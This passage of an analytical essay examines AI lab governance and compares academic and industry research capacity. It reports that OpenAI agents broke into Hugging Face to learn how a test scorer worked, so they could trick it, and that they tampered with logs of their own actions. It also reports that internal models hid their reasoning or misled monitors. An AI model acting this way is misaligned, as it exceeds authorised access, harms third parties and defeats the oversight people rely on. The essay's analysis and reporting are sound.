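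The departures also have an ordinary business explanation. OpenAI was preparing to go public, and its chief revenue officer and former chief operating officer left at about the same time as the safety staff. Altman had told employees to drop what he called side quests and focus on the core ChatGPT business. One person familiar with the changes told Axios they were an overdue removal of weak leaders.

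That explanation does not rule out a conflict between business and safety, because a company that is cutting whatever doesn't serve its main product may cut safety research for the same reason it cuts a video app. Still, OpenAI kept some of the people, including Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February and stayed to study AI that improves itself. A company can also close a team while assigning more people to its work. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing how many staff and how much computing power it gave to safety before and after each change.

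### What OpenAI disclosed about the Hugging Face break-in

Some of the best evidence in the labs' favour also comes from the summer of 2026. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked its systems, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an internal alert led OpenAI's staff to evidence against their own models. The company took responsibility on 21 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

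OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face breach about a day after it found the evidence. Meta's Mercury study took five years to become public, and did so only because of a lawsuit. But OpenAI had less freedom to stay silent than Meta did, because Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the police, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes. An investigation might have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway. A lab that finds harm nobody else has noticed can stay silent more easily, so disclosing it would be stronger evidence of candour.

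OpenAI said little at first. Executives elsewhere in the industry pressed it for more, and on 24 July it promised a technical report without giving a date, according to Fortune (2026). It gave some details at a security conference on 5 August and published the 37-page report three weeks later. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, published a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had asked them to write. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their unedited reasoning.

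In July OpenAI said that its agent went to Hugging Face because it expected to find the answers to a hacking test there. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood, later found that the agents could already produce answers. They attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had not properly earned. The agents also worked on tampering with the logs of their own actions. Tricking scorers and tampering with logs is more worrying than stealing answers, because people rely on both to find out when a model has misbehaved.

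OpenAI deserves some credit for this correction, since nobody could have made it without the transcripts. But the company set the limits of the review. METR and Redwood looked only at 7 to 13 July, although the activity that led to the attack had begun in May. OpenAI's own report covered the longer period but omitted the instructions its researchers had given the agents, so outsiders can't tell whether the wording made the attack more likely. The report also left out the examples of the agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at the conference.

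After OpenAI came forward, other labs had reason to search their own records. Anthropic then said it too had found evidence that its models had breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### The August slowdown

On 7 August OpenAI announced it was pausing some work on Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in. After several days of tests, the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical, the highest danger level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on difficult targets when given only a general goal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI had not rated any earlier model above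 High, the level below.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while researchers ran smaller tests. Much of the other work on Astra had to wait until it met stricter security rules.

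OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Before the break-in, it had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which a model could use tools. Now, if an automated system finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

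This was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring would add about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The delay may have hurt the company more than the expense, because a few weeks can decide which lab has the best model.

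The episode is good evidence that labs don't always put products first. It also shows that somebody at OpenAI could still delay a model after the disputed changes to Preparedness. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was proud the company was "erring on the side of caution".

But the company also had business reasons to pause. A second break-in would hurt a lab that is about to sell shares, and a model capable of attacking hardened systems could do its maker a great deal of damage. The pause was also limited, since other research and product work continued. OpenAI's framework had already committed it to pause development at the Critical level. Anthropic had withdrawn a comparable commitment in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

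OpenAI's executives decided which work to stop and when to resume it. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the government of the delay. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra in September. The company's framework has danger levels for hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself, but none for job losses or loneliness among users. If OpenAI's economists had found that Astra would sharply reduce junior hiring, the framework would not have required anyone to slow down.

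## Whether charters and published commitments bind a lab's leaders

Before OpenAI knew what Astra could do, it had promised to pause at the Critical level. Companies make such promises early so that their leaders find it harder to choose profit later. They can also write a public purpose into their charters, or let people with no stake in the business choose some of the directors. These measures fall between full discretion and outside control, because the company limits its own leaders without waiting for a legislature. Their strength depends on who can enforce them and how easily the leaders can change them.

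### OpenAI's foundation

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's business, which is a public benefit corporation whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. OpenAI signed an agreement with California's attorney general when it adopted this structure in October 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The foundation owns only 26% of the company but can appoint and remove every director. Its Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds.

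The agreement is stronger than an ordinary promise because a public official can cite it if OpenAI breaks the terms. But unless the committee chooses to step in, Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after an internal group assesses its risks.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" in that position. Exceptions include Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and observes the company's board without a vote. OpenAI also dropped its commitment to safety from its mission statement, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders?*, though OpenAI's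 website still mentions safety when it discusses the mission.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its strongest legal power and fired Altman. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors pressed for his reinstatement, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that they had acted over a breakdown in trust, not AI safety, so nobody knows how staff would react if a board stopped a dangerous model. Still, the directors had the legal right to fire Altman but could not make the decision last. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues that the groups around a private AI company may threaten its mission more than its shareholders do.

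### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, describes the directors' duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

Delaware law lets only stockholders enforce the directors' duty to balance stockholders' interests with those of other people the company affects. A junior analyst who lost a job to Claude might be one of those people, but couldn't sue the directors for neglecting the analyst's interests. Directors satisfy the duty if they are informed and disinterested and make a decision that some sensible person could approve.

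A public benefit charter permits directors to favour the public more than it forces them to. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates the value of that permission with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing, Gadinis says, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate. A public benefit charter is meant to prevent that situation. But other experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society.

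Anthropic's more unusual device is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five trustees with no financial stake in the company and elects four of the seven directors through a special share. The founders hold another special share, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Share class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
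|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | At most 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | No |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

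In October 2026 the trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. The fifth seat was empty. None of the four is best known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes an AI newsletter, says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Sitting trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, according to Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026).

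The trustees' main power is to replace directors, but if directors release a dangerous model, customers may already be using it by the time the trustees act. Kevin Frazier, who directs a law programme on AI at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule reserving such a release decision for the board. The trustees do receive advance notice of certain major actions, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

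The founders could also get rid of the trust if all seven agreed and they won a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model. Requiring all seven founders to agree is a real protection, since any one of them could block the move.

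Until the listing, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust, according to a Harvard paper that Fortune (2026) covered in June. Governance Intelligence reports the paper's assessment that this power protected investors but weakened directors who wanted to put safety first. The new rules seem to have moved the power from investors to founders. That helps safety if the founders care about it more than investors do, but it makes the trust a weaker check on the founders.

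### Google DeepMind and the AI Now comparison

Google DeepMind describes its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity, but it has no foundation or trust to protect that mission. It belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit company whose directors answer to shareholders. Google put its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, but it was not legally binding.

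Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compared all three companies in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, which researches AI in the public interest. Lévesque concludes that their legal forms differ but that all three resolve conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. Building and running AI costs so much that the companies must keep raising capital, and Lévesque finds that their structures can't withstand that pressure.

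This claim is too strong if it is applied to every conflict. OpenAI accepted real costs when it paused training in August 2026. In February, Anthropic resisted demands from the US Department of Defense at great risk to its business. A comparison of three companies also can't show how any of them would have behaved under a different structure.

Lévesque's doubts about legal form are better supported. According to LexBlog, OpenAI had a more elaborate structure than Anthropic but did not visibly resist the Defense Department. LexBlog attributes the difference between the two companies to "leadership conviction, not corporate form". If that is right, Anthropic's resistance is a reason to trust its current leaders, but not to expect the same of their successors.

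### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Safety frameworks are easier to change than charters. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

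Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment on 24 February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to keep such promises "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it was keeping what had worked and making its decisions more transparent and accountable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) provides for a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review.

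Anthropic replaced a promise to stop with promises to plan, report and admit reviewers. The collective action problem behind its decision is real, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the original promise in 2023. A promise is most needed when it is hard to keep, and the change suggests that this one would hold only while keeping it was easy.

By 26 May Anthropic had issued three more versions, according to its own list. Frequent revision may improve a policy, but also makes it harder for outsiders to hold the company to any one text. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider any lab's safety commitments worthless.

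### The MisAnthropic Statement

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, brought the dropped promise back into the news on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signers included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible.

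Constantin (2026) sets out the organisers' three charges against Anthropic in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. The organisers said Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, yet presents such AI to investors as a core advantage. They also said it dropped its commitment to pause and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The charge about the pause is accurate, but the signers are wrong that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly", since it published the new policy and explained it in a blog post. The range of signers shows how widely the company is distrusted. It is weaker evidence of what happens inside Anthropic, because few of them have worked there and some run or co-founded other AI companies. The organisers accept that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but single it out because it uses a reputation for safety to win money and influence.

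Dario Amodei responded to doubts about the listing the next day by promising to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe and under human control. He also said the company would not bend to business or political pressure. Mowshowitz, however, had read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. Amodei's promise went further, but he gave no threshold that would trigger a delay and no penalty for breaking it.

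### Employees who fear their own models

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates said the models were hard or impossible to control in tests, and sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives no longer grasped how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that leaders would put profit first.

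OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security.

The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a small share of either workforce. They also describe fears about what executives will do, and both companies are still holding the models back. The companies may be doing this out of caution, or because a model they can't control is hard to sell.

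The report also shows a gap in the commitments. Staff are debating whether to keep the best models for internal use only, and a power to halt releases does little about models the company never plans to release. Anthropic partly accepted this when it told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A lab could use such a model to build its successor, so a commitment limited to public products would not cover some of the most dangerous work.

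### What a rewritable promise is worth

Critics argue that if a company's leaders can rewrite a commitment, they still have discretion. Defenders reply that going back on a public promise is costly, and that legislators can later turn the promise into law. On the defenders' view, leaders will keep a promise when:

cost of keeping it < damage to reputation + legal penalties

Legal penalties are small at present. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to figures that Lévesque cites, or about $3.7 billion a month. Losing 1% of one month's revenue to a delay would cost it $37 million, while the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million. Almost all the pressure on a lab's leaders to keep their commitments therefore has to come from the risk to their reputation.

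Investors don't seem to have punished Anthropic for dropping the promise, since it raised a record sum from them nine months later. The damage may be greater among safety researchers, who can take jobs elsewhere, and among legislators, who may trust the company less when it proposes its own rules. OpenAI's August pause is better evidence for the defenders, because the company did roughly what its framework had committed it to do, though nobody can tell whether it would have paused without the framework.

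GovAI reports that the labs' frameworks also served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. Once several labs had published frameworks voluntarily, it was hard to argue that requiring them was impractical. The American laws adopted the practice of publishing a framework but not Anthropic's original promise to pause, which was the most demanding commitment. That promise stayed voluntary, and Anthropic withdrew it.

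A commitment binds a lab's leaders more tightly when someone they can't remove can enforce it. OpenAI's agreement with the attorney general comes closest to meeting this condition. Anthropic's trust gives outsiders real power over the board but depends on the founders' continued consent, and Anthropic's scaling policy depends on the company itself. None of these arrangements requires a lab to study AI's effects on hiring or loneliness. Anthropic's trustees could choose directors who would insist on such research, but they aren't required to.

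### What stock market listings may change

Anthropic's listing on 19 November valued it at $1.5 trillion. OpenAI filed preliminary papers in June for its own listing, but Altman said in September that the company had delayed it.

Everyone at a lab can see in its daily share price how much caution costs. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold about $232 billion of its shares, by NPR's figures, or nearly $44 million each on average. Tallarita expects investors to press the company if safety decisions hurt the price. Employees with that much at stake may hesitate to support a long pause, though they can also better afford to resign in protest.

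Amodei argues that the money strengthens Anthropic's resolve to do the right thing. A company with plenty of cash does have less need to please its next investor. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, according to Mowshowitz, and raised about $107 billion more in November. But it has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, so it will need its sales to keep growing.

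In *Coming Soon* (2026), the announcement of the AI Now report, Lévesque predicts that stock market listings will weaken the incentive to put mission above profit but will also give campaigners new ways to apply pressure, including shareholder activism. At Anthropic, activists can't win a general vote against the founders, who hold 50.1% of the vote, but activists can sue more easily once the company is listed. Stockholders of an unlisted public benefit corporation need 2% of its shares to sue over how it balances its duties, which would be $30 billion worth at Anthropic's initial valuation. If the company is listed, $2 million worth is enough.

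Lévesque also points to securities law, which makes listed companies disclose more and answer for what they tell investors. It has already had some effect. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier post on the website AI Lab Watch, criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details of its trust. The company disclosed much more about the trust's powers when it wanted to sell shares. But securities law protects investors, who might welcome a finding that Claude was replacing junior staff. Anthropic has also warned investors that its safeguards may fail, which would make it harder for them to argue later that it had misled them.

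A stock market listing could also put OpenAI's stronger arrangement at risk. One expert told Fortune that if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price, OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement, though they could refuse.

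## What university researchers lack compared with the labs

University researchers have far less computing power and money than the labs, keep losing colleagues to them, and get new models later. Universities still look like the natural place to study hiring or loneliness, because no charter or safety framework obliges a lab to do so. Professors also don't answer to a lab's executives, and many have permanent posts.

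In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Stanford economist Bharat Chandar and Frazier write that knowledge of AI is becoming concentrated in what they call the "Silicon Tower". Their friends and colleagues have left Stanford, the University of Texas and other universities. Chandar and Frazier worry that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build.

### Computing power

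In the early 2010s, academic labs developed about 65% of large machine-learning models without a company's help. Their share fell below 10% in the 2020s, according to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 爱范儿. By 2022, companies working alone were building about 81% of frontier models.

A psychologist can study how people use a chatbot without building one, but safety researchers need more computing because they often have to retrain a model or run it thousands of times to see when it misbehaves. When Anca Dragan, a professor at Berkeley, joined Google DeepMind, she made clear that she needed the data, computing and budget to do safety research on frontier models.

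By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). Each researcher in the top tenth by usage used more than $7,000 a day. Over 250 working days, that comes to at least $150,000 for the median researcher and $1.75 million for someone in the top tenth. The AI costs OpenAI less than list price, but a university would have to pay close to list price.

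OpenAI also reported that its AI agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every day its research staff worked. OpenAI calculated this figure for its whole research organisation, though Chandar and Frazier attribute it to the median researcher. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this means 24.8 hours of agent running time for every eight hours of human work. Several agents can run at once, and some of their output is useless. In the previous six months, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. So OpenAI's research is not moving four times as fast, and the company expects overall progress to lag behind such measures.

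Governments have tried to narrow the gap with shared computers. In January 2023, a US federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource to give academics computing power and data, at an estimated cost of $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research, opened a pilot in January 2024 with contributions from companies including Nvidia and Microsoft. In July 2025, Britain opened Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 advanced chips. These machines let academics train and test their own models, but don't give them a copy of a commercial model such as Claude or records of how people use it.

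### Money

Meta reported spending $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024. Over the four years of the Biden administration, US federal grants for research on misinformation and disinformation came to $267 million, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, and some of that went to the private sector. The comparison is simple to work out:

1% of Meta's spending in 2024 = $43.8 billion × 0.01 = $438 million

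The government spent $267 million on the subject over four years. At its 2024 rate, Meta would have spent that much in a little over two days.

Meta's research budget also pays for headsets, software and AI models, and outsiders don't know how much goes to studying the effects on people. The comparison is therefore a better guide to what Meta could spend on that work than to what it does spend. Governments also fund research on subjects other than misinformation. Still, even the full National AI Research Resource, at about $433 million a year, would have cost roughly 1% of Meta's 2024 research budget.

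*How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) mentions that Meta reportedly offered a single AI researcher $250 million over four years. That is nearly as much as all federal misinformation grants over the same length of time.

Public money has also become less dependable. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants that no longer matched its priorities, including some on misinformation. The White House asked Congress to cut the foundation's 2026 budget by more than half, but Congress approved a much smaller cut. Bak-Coleman and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that the government was playing down or ending whole streams of research on social media. A professor who studies a politically sensitive effect of AI may therefore face pressure from a government even when free of pressure from a lab.

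Non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research, which analysed the Hugging Face break-in, are another alternative to the labs. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* points out that non-profits now do much of the safety research, have more resources than universities and can move faster.

### People

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on who leaves academia. It links researchers' publications to confidential US census records of their jobs and pay, following 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021. The table compares its figures with numbers from Stanford's AI Index, as reported by 爱范儿, on where people go after an AI doctorate.

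| | Universities | Industry | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs who took jobs there | 20% | 70.7% | 2022 |
| Published AI researchers who worked there | 32% | 68% | 2019 |
| Pay at the 99th percentile, in 2015 dollars | $392,000 | $1.94 million | 2021 |

In 2011 new PhDs divided almost equally between industry and academia. The pay gap at the top was about $294,000 in 2001 and grew fivefold by 2021. But "industry" in the census figures means any employer outside higher education, including hospitals and research non-profits, so the labs employ far fewer than 68% of these researchers. All the figures stop before or soon after ChatGPT appeared, and the gap has probably widened since.

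Young researchers are the most likely to leave for industry. About 4.4% of academic AI researchers under 40 left in 2010, and about 6.6% in 2021. Around 70% of all those who left were still in industry five years later.

Researchers who leave universities for industry publish much less. Akcigit and colleagues compared them with researchers who moved between universities, because both groups were willing to change jobs. Three years after the move, those who had gone to industry were writing 64% fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison, and receiving more than six times as many patents. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes it more likely that moving to industry caused the change.

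*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) reports a similar result from data on 150,000 computer scientists between 2005 and 2020. The study compared people whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar people whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that these moves reduce the number of published AI papers by about 1,000 a year, because researchers who move to those firms publish less.

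Both studies cover mainly technical researchers. By 2026 the labs were also hiring the people who might have assessed AI's effects on society. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that between May and late July, Google and Anthropic recruited three leading economics professors who study AI and jobs, from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia. Two professors at Stanford's business school, Andrew Hall and Chad Jones, are away this academic year, and the school's dean said she worried about losing faculty to the labs (*Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI*, The News International, 2026). 爱范儿 cites a rough count by The Atlantic of more than 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies.

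Eighty professors are few compared with all those in the relevant fields, and some may return with knowledge they could not have gained elsewhere. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls this the ideal but expects most colleagues who use a sabbatical to join a lab to stay there, according to 张, in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. He says it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and go back to working with graduate students who have little equipment.

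A professor can sometimes work for a university and an AI lab at the same time. Some academics told Fortune (2025) that these joint posts were as common as ever, while others thought that competition for talent had made them rarer. Joint posts keep professors teaching, but they also mean that potential critics of the labs work for one.

Universities are, however, competing to hire philosophers who specialise in AI, although only a handful of scholars benefit and the wider humanities job market is bleak (Palmer, 2026, *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree*). Universities also still produce most of the open research. Industry's share of AI researchers rose from 48% to 68% over two decades, but its share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32% over roughly the same period.

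### Early sight of models

Chandar and Frazier write that lab researchers have models months ahead of the ones the public can use. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but its staff were already running experiments with Astra-class models in July. A university team without special permission could not have tested Astra before its release.

Outsiders then have to work quickly, because a lab may replace the model before they finish. One expert told Bo and colleagues that researchers can't always test frequently updated models on people. Suppose a study of chatbots and loneliness takes a year, including ethics approval, recruitment and follow-up, and the lab releases a new model every four months. By the time the results appear, the model in the study is three versions old. The findings may still hold, but the lab can say it has fixed the problem, and checking that claim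 would take another year.

For safety research, seeing models before release may be the most important of the four advantages, because after release it is too late to keep a dangerous capability from the public. Advance notice would also help research on social effects. Economists and psychologists who knew that a much more capable model was two months away could survey firms or users before its release and compare the results with what happened afterwards.

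### What researchers say about studying people

A shortage of money is most obvious in research on people, which Bo and colleagues asked experts about in a study published in August 2026. Of the 93 people they surveyed, 32 did mainly technical work, 26 studied how technology and society interact, 25 worked on governance and 10 on ethical or philosophical questions. Nearly all lived in North America or Europe. Of the 17 they also interviewed, 14 were academics, two worked for non-profits and one in industry.

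Survey respondents rated how much various obstacles had affected their research on people, from 0 (no effect) to 4 (a large effect). Lack of time scored highest at 2.6, followed by funding at 2.3 and finding participants at 1.8. One interviewee had planned a $300,000 experiment on how people interact with AI but had to abandon it after losing a grant. Another said a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000, so the same money could fund 300 of them.

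Meeting ethics requirements scored only 1.0 as an obstacle, although interviewees complained that waiting for approval can interrupt a project. Technical researchers, who have less experience with ethics review, rated it a bigger obstacle than those who study technology and society (1.6 against 0.67). Outside universities, the lack of formal review made risky studies on people harder to do. A manager at one non-profit dealt with this by paying for student fellowships at universities, which the manager considered more neutral and better supervised.

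Ethics review can also put academics at a disadvantage. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that technology companies can run and publish experiments that a university ethics board would not allow. Outside researchers have no ethical way to repeat such an experiment to check the result.

The interviewees had mixed feelings about the companies' data. Several doubted that the labs' research was rigorous or neutral, and the non-profit manager said that the labs have a business interest in making their models look robust. But Bo and colleagues also stress the value of the companies' skilled researchers and data on real use. One academic thought that companies doing risky research should behave more like universities instead of relying on internal tests. Bo and colleagues suggest that non-profits could arrange for academics to use company data under independent ethical supervision.

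Those who agreed to an interview probably already valued research on people. Their accounts of the obstacles they faced are more persuasive than their views of industry, since they experienced those obstacles themselves. Some of the obstacles had nothing to do with the labs. One doctoral student's adviser cared only about improving benchmark scores, and the student was trying to slip social questions into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research.

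### Research that needs little from a lab

A university team can do important work without any of the labs' advantages. The best example is the Stanford study of young workers' jobs, which Chandar co-wrote using ADP's payroll records.

These monthly records cover millions of American workers and give their age, occupation and employer. The economists sorted occupations into five groups according to how much of the work AI could do, and tracked employment in each group by age. A simple comparison might mislead, because a firm that cuts junior programmers may be cutting everyone. So they also compared groups within the same firm in the same month:

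effect = change in young staff in highly exposed jobs − change in young staff in the least exposed jobs

If sales fall and a firm shrinks both groups by 10%, the estimated effect is zero, but if it shrinks only the exposed group, the estimate includes the difference. This method removes the influence of anything that affects a whole firm equally, but not of something that affects one occupation, such as firms cutting back after hiring too many programmers during the pandemic. The economists tested for that by leaving out computer occupations, and found the same pattern.

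"Canaries in the Coal Mine?", first published in August 2025, estimated a 13% employment shortfall for the youngest workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. The shortfall is 19% in the latest data. Older workers in the same occupations had fared much better.

No lab's usage logs could have replaced this study, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't know the ages and employment histories of their customers' staff. But the economists did rely on data that Anthropic had chosen to publish about how people use Claude, which helped them separate jobs in which AI replaces people from those in which it assists them. They also depended on ADP, another private company with less at stake in the answer.

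Open-weight models also help, because their makers publish the numbers that the models learned in training. Anyone with suitable chips can run such a model, alter it and examine how it works inside. The best of them are some months behind the labs' strongest models, but many of the failures that worry safety researchers, such as deception and flattery, appear in weaker models too. Academics can also keep a copy, so they can finish a study on the same model even if the lab replaces it halfway through.

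Universities make some of these models. A Stanford doctoral student working under Sanmi Koyejo developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded example, according to 张. Koyejo joined Meta in July 2026. Jennifer Chayes, who leads Berkeley's computing college, fears that such departures will weaken open AI research in the West.

AI agents may also make research cheaper. OpenAI says its systems can now do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. An academic who spent $600 a day on agents for 20 working days would pay $12,000, which many grants could cover and which is less than it costs to employ an assistant for a year. Anthropic's experiments with automated alignment researchers cost a similar amount or less.

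The savings will be uneven, however. An agent can write code, clean data and run a benchmark, but it can't shorten a six-month study of loneliness or persuade 2,000 people to take part. It might save only a small part of the $300,000 the abandoned experiment would have cost. Cheaper agents could therefore push academics further towards computational papers, which were already cheap, and away from the studies of people that experts say are missing.

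### Would money be enough?

Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that universities can't compete with the labs at the frontier and should stop trying. They would have universities concentrate on judging the quality of research, checking whether others can reproduce it, and acting as a counterweight to private interests. This division of labour is sensible and would cost far less than building a rival to Claude. But Chesterman and Loy acknowledge that universities find it increasingly hard to examine or challenge proprietary systems. Even with a large grant, a professor can't reproduce a result from a model that no longer exists outside Anthropic.

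If a foundation gave Chandar and his colleagues $50 million to find out whether Claude reduces junior hiring among Anthropic's customers, they could buy more payroll data and hire a large team. But payroll records don't show which employers use Claude, so the team would have to ask each firm. Many wouldn't answer, and those that had replaced junior staff might be the least willing. Anthropic could supply a list of its business customers and their usage for almost nothing.

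When a lab won't share its data, researchers with enough money can often collect a substitute by surveying employers or paying chatbot users for copies of their conversations. These methods are slower and more expensive than using a lab's records, and the people who volunteer may differ from those who don't. They are still much better than nothing, and for some questions they are better than the lab's records, because a survey can reach people who have stopped using a chatbot or never started.

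University researchers have no substitute for access to a lab's unreleased models and internal studies. Ten times the funding would not have helped a university find out in July 2026 whether Astra could break into well-defended systems. More money for safety research would mainly fund work on open-weight and released models. That work is useful, but it can't show whether a lab should hold back its next model.

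University researchers need money as well as access to the companies' data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that even with this data, outsiders will never have the resources to study it as thoroughly as the companies can. Akcigit and colleagues suggest that public computing and rules on access to data may matter as much as traditional research subsidies.

Matching the labs' salaries would be a poor use of public funds. Paying 100 top researchers an extra $1.5 million or so a year would cost about $150 million annually, more than twice what the federal government spent each year on misinformation grants. The same sum would pay for 500 experiments at $300,000 each. Many academics also leave for reasons other than pay. Dragan wanted data, computing and a budget, and Gonzalez's colleagues will find it hard to return to poorly equipped departments. If researchers could study the newest models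 from a university, some would have less reason to leave.

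## How outsiders get access to a lab's models and data

Outside researchers may need three things that a lab controls:
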